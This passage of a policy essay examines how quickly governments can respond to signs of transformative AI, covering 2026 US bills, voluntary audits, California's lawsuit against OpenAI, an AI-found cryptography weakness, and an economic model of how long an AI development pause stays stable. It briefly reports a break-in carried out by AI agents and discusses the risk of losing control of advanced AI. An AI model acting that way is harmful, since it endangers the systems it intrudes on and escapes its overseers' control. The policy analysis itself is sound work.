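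Some political leaders saw no need to hurry. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and that the Speaker of the House said AI legislation could not be rushed. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who helped draft them, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

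The White House chose a voluntary accord, which six companies signed on September 29. It had no deadlines until December, when the administration's AI task force gave the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and reviews by company boards. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

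California served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of the company's choices. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

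On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would pursue such an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

It is hard to know how much of this the break-in caused, because Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in April, and in September a researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade. But people clearly acted without an agreed alarm, which supports Grace's view. Yudkowsky was right that no event would produce agreement, since the president and the heads of the leading companies drew opposite conclusions within days of each other. Less than five months is too short to judge whether Congress will act.

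The agents were far from superintelligent, but the fear that politicians would treat a warning shot like this break-in as only an ordinary hacking problem has not come true so far. Some did treat it that way. In September, however, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and by December another proposal would have let the government limit how fast AI improves.

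### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI but had enacted none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

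| Proposal | How strict it is | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | A model needs approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government sets binding standards and can limit the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problems described in the two previous sections. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model off the market. The government could also cap the growth of capabilities and require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues see the Act's timing as a weakness. The commerce secretary could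 issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months later.

If Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, those measures would have begun in about June 2028, almost two years after the break-in. Congress is unlikely to pass it soon, as only one Republican backs it. Developers are also pressing for milder rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges Anthropic's bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today.

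### How long real responses have taken

The table compares these efforts with older ones. The comparison is rough because some of the periods begin with an alarming event and others with a formal proposal.

| Response | From | To | Time | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US scheme for testing powerful models | Mythos Preview announced, April 2026 | Framework finished, August 2026 | 4 months | No |
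| Outside auditors at six developers | OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | Deadline, December 2026 | 5 months | No |
| Two developers' switch to new cryptography | Announcement, December 2026 | First half of 2027, as planned | Up to 7 months | No |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 months | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Enactment, if it comes | Most measures start | 18 months | Yes |
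| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Rules for general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 52 months | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | US scientific report, 1976 | Countries sign, 1987 | 11 years | Yes |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks begin, 2013 | Draft text due, 2028 | 15 years | Undecided |

Every response that took less than a year is voluntary. The US testing scheme shows how a government can act faster by settling for a weaker measure. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the chiefs of the big banks, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. An executive order was ready to sign on May 21, but Trump cancelled the signing because he feared the order would weaken America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 shortened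 the government's review of each model and explicitly ruled out using the scheme to require licences, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Agencies then had 60 days to work out the details (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*).

The slowest response covered here is to weapons that choose their own targets. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments took 13 years to agree to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

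Most of the time it takes to bring a binding rule into force is spent arguing over whether to adopt it. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and only 12 of the EU AI Act's 52 months came after it became law. Under the first section's definitions, much of the argument counts as detection delay, because people are still deciding whether the danger is real enough to act on. They can have that argument before a warning sign appears. California had already debated a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, before lawmakers introduced SB 53. SB 53 took effect 12 months after it was introduced, but 23 months after the first bill was introduced in February 2024.

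Legislatures can move faster in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after September 11, partly because it drew on proposals officials had wanted for years. But a warning sign of transformative AI as plain as those attacks would probably appear late, leaving less time to respond.

### A fast response that took years to prepare

In early December 2026, the public learned that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

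They told the US government first. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The US government had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

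Almost everything that delayed the other responses was absent here. The companies reported a specific finding, specialists could check it, and the agency that received it had the authority to tell network operators what to do. Most importantly, a replacement already existed. In 2016 the US standards agency began looking for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers, and it published its first standards in 2024. The companies' plan to switch within seven months therefore depends on eight years of work that engineers did because of a different danger. Without that work, the warning would have started a search for new algorithms. The switch covers only the companies' own systems, and the rest of the internet will take longer.

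### A pause that becomes harder to keep

A government short of time might try to gain some by agreeing with its main rival to pause AI development. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a reason to think such a pause would become less stable the longer it lasted.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly breaks its promise, the leader has to find out and restart its own work before the follower draws level:

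**Detection time + restart time < catch-up time**

This is the condition for positive usable time, with the follower's catch-up time in place of the lead time.

A follower that is six months behind needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it gets much of its progress by learning from the leader. There is less to learn as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research has a constant speed, then

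**Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d**

where d is the share of the remaining gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is how many times larger this contribution is than the follower's own research at the start.

As a simplified example, suppose the follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month, 0.8 by learning from the leader and 0.2 by its own research. Then d is 0.8 ÷ 6, or 13%, u is 4, and the catch-up time is ln 5 ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months, twice the original six-month lead.

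In the model, the pause stops capabilities research, but both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat two years into the pause therefore has four times the research capacity of one that cheats on the first day. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

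A fixed inspection schedule can fail because the time a follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause. Suppose that inspectors need ten months to discover a secret programme. At the start of the pause, catching up takes twelve months, so the leader would have two months left to restart. A year later, catching up takes only 8.61 months, and the follower would pass the leader before inspectors discovered the programme.

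Closer monitoring would help, but it costs money. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being stopped in time. A country that the other catches in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more intensive monitoring:

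| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Payoff from cooperating after paying for monitoring | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

When the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, so they would rather race. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Even before then, a country that cheated anyway under the minimum level of monitoring would succeed about 68% of the time.

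The date of 18.9 months is an illustration, because Gan chose most of the numbers behind it. No evidence guides the values that the two governments place on survival and on strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Changing one input at a time moves the date a great deal:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
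|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The falling catch-up time is a firmer result, because it depends on compute growing during the pause and not on anyone's payoffs. Compute may grow more slowly than the assumed doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year. The electrical power of OpenAI's data centers only roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, although newer chips also do more with each watt. An agreement could also prevent this growth. If the two countries stopped installing new chips as well as pausing, and inspectors could verify this, the catch-up time would stay the same.

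The model also assumes that being overtaken is itself a defeat. In one simulation, the leader observes a 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, in month 39.6. If all that mattered was who built such AI first, the follower would have gained nothing decisive by cheating, and the agreement could last longer than Gan calculates.

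The AI Futures Project has proposed an American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that cooperation holds in the main example. It might last if monitoring were cheap and the two countries could restart quickly. They would also need to use the time well. A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), estimates that even with every chip devoted to it, safety research would take at least 17.2 months to bring the risk of losing control of very advanced AI down to about 1% a month. That only just fits within the 18.9 months. However, nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were half as productive as the paper assumes, the work would take almost three years.

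### Which responses have to be ready first

Suppose that officials learn of a near-transformative system three months after it first exists, the longest delay under a quarterly reporting rule that works perfectly. The next table subtracts those three months and the time each response takes from intervals of one, three and ten years. It allows one month for an emergency order, six months for Congress to pass a law, and another 18 months before the law's main measures start. The times for the order and the law are guesses, and the other times come from the cases above.

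| Response begun after the sign | Time it takes | Months to spare: 1-year interval | 3-year interval | 10-year interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under an existing law | 1 month | 8 | 32 | 116 |
| Voluntary audits | 5 months | 4 | 28 | 112 |
| Switch to a finished technical standard | 7 months | 2 | 26 | 110 |
| State law like SB 53 | 12 months | −3 | 21 | 105 |
| Federal law with an 18-month start | 24 months | −15 | 9 | 93 |
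| Law like the EU AI Act | 52 months | −43 | −19 | 65 |
| Treaty like the Montreal Protocol | 11 years | −123 | −99 | −15 |

Davidson gives about a 25% chance that the interval is under one year and a 50% chance that it is under three. If lawmakers started only when they saw the sign, any new law would therefore have at least a 25% chance of coming too late, and a law as broad as the EU's would have at least a 50% chance. A treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would come too late even for the ten-year interval.

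A legislature can deal with the one-year case by granting powers now for use when needed, such as the emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act. These orders would let an official act without waiting for Congress. They would not commit the government to a particular response, which answers Sarma and colleagues' objection to automatic triggers. But an official could misuse such powers or act on a false alarm, so the law also needs time limits and court review.

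An agreement to pause needs even more preparation. Before it began, both sides would have to know how many chips the other has, let inspectors into data centers and settle what counts as a violation. Governments could do all of this before they agree that TAI is near. Each side would also have to keep its research teams able to restart, because in Gan's example a two-month delay in restarting shortens cooperation by eight months.

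Safety research has to start early because nobody can legislate its results. If it needs at least 17 months even with every available chip, it won't finish within a one-year interval, and it might not finish within three years on the small share of compute it would normally get.

Help for people who lose their jobs can start later than other responses. Firms will probably need years to put AI systems to use across the economy, so a labor ministry would have some time after the warning sign appeared. It would still be wise to design the payments beforehand, because improving unemployment insurance also takes years, and automation might spread too quickly to allow that much time.
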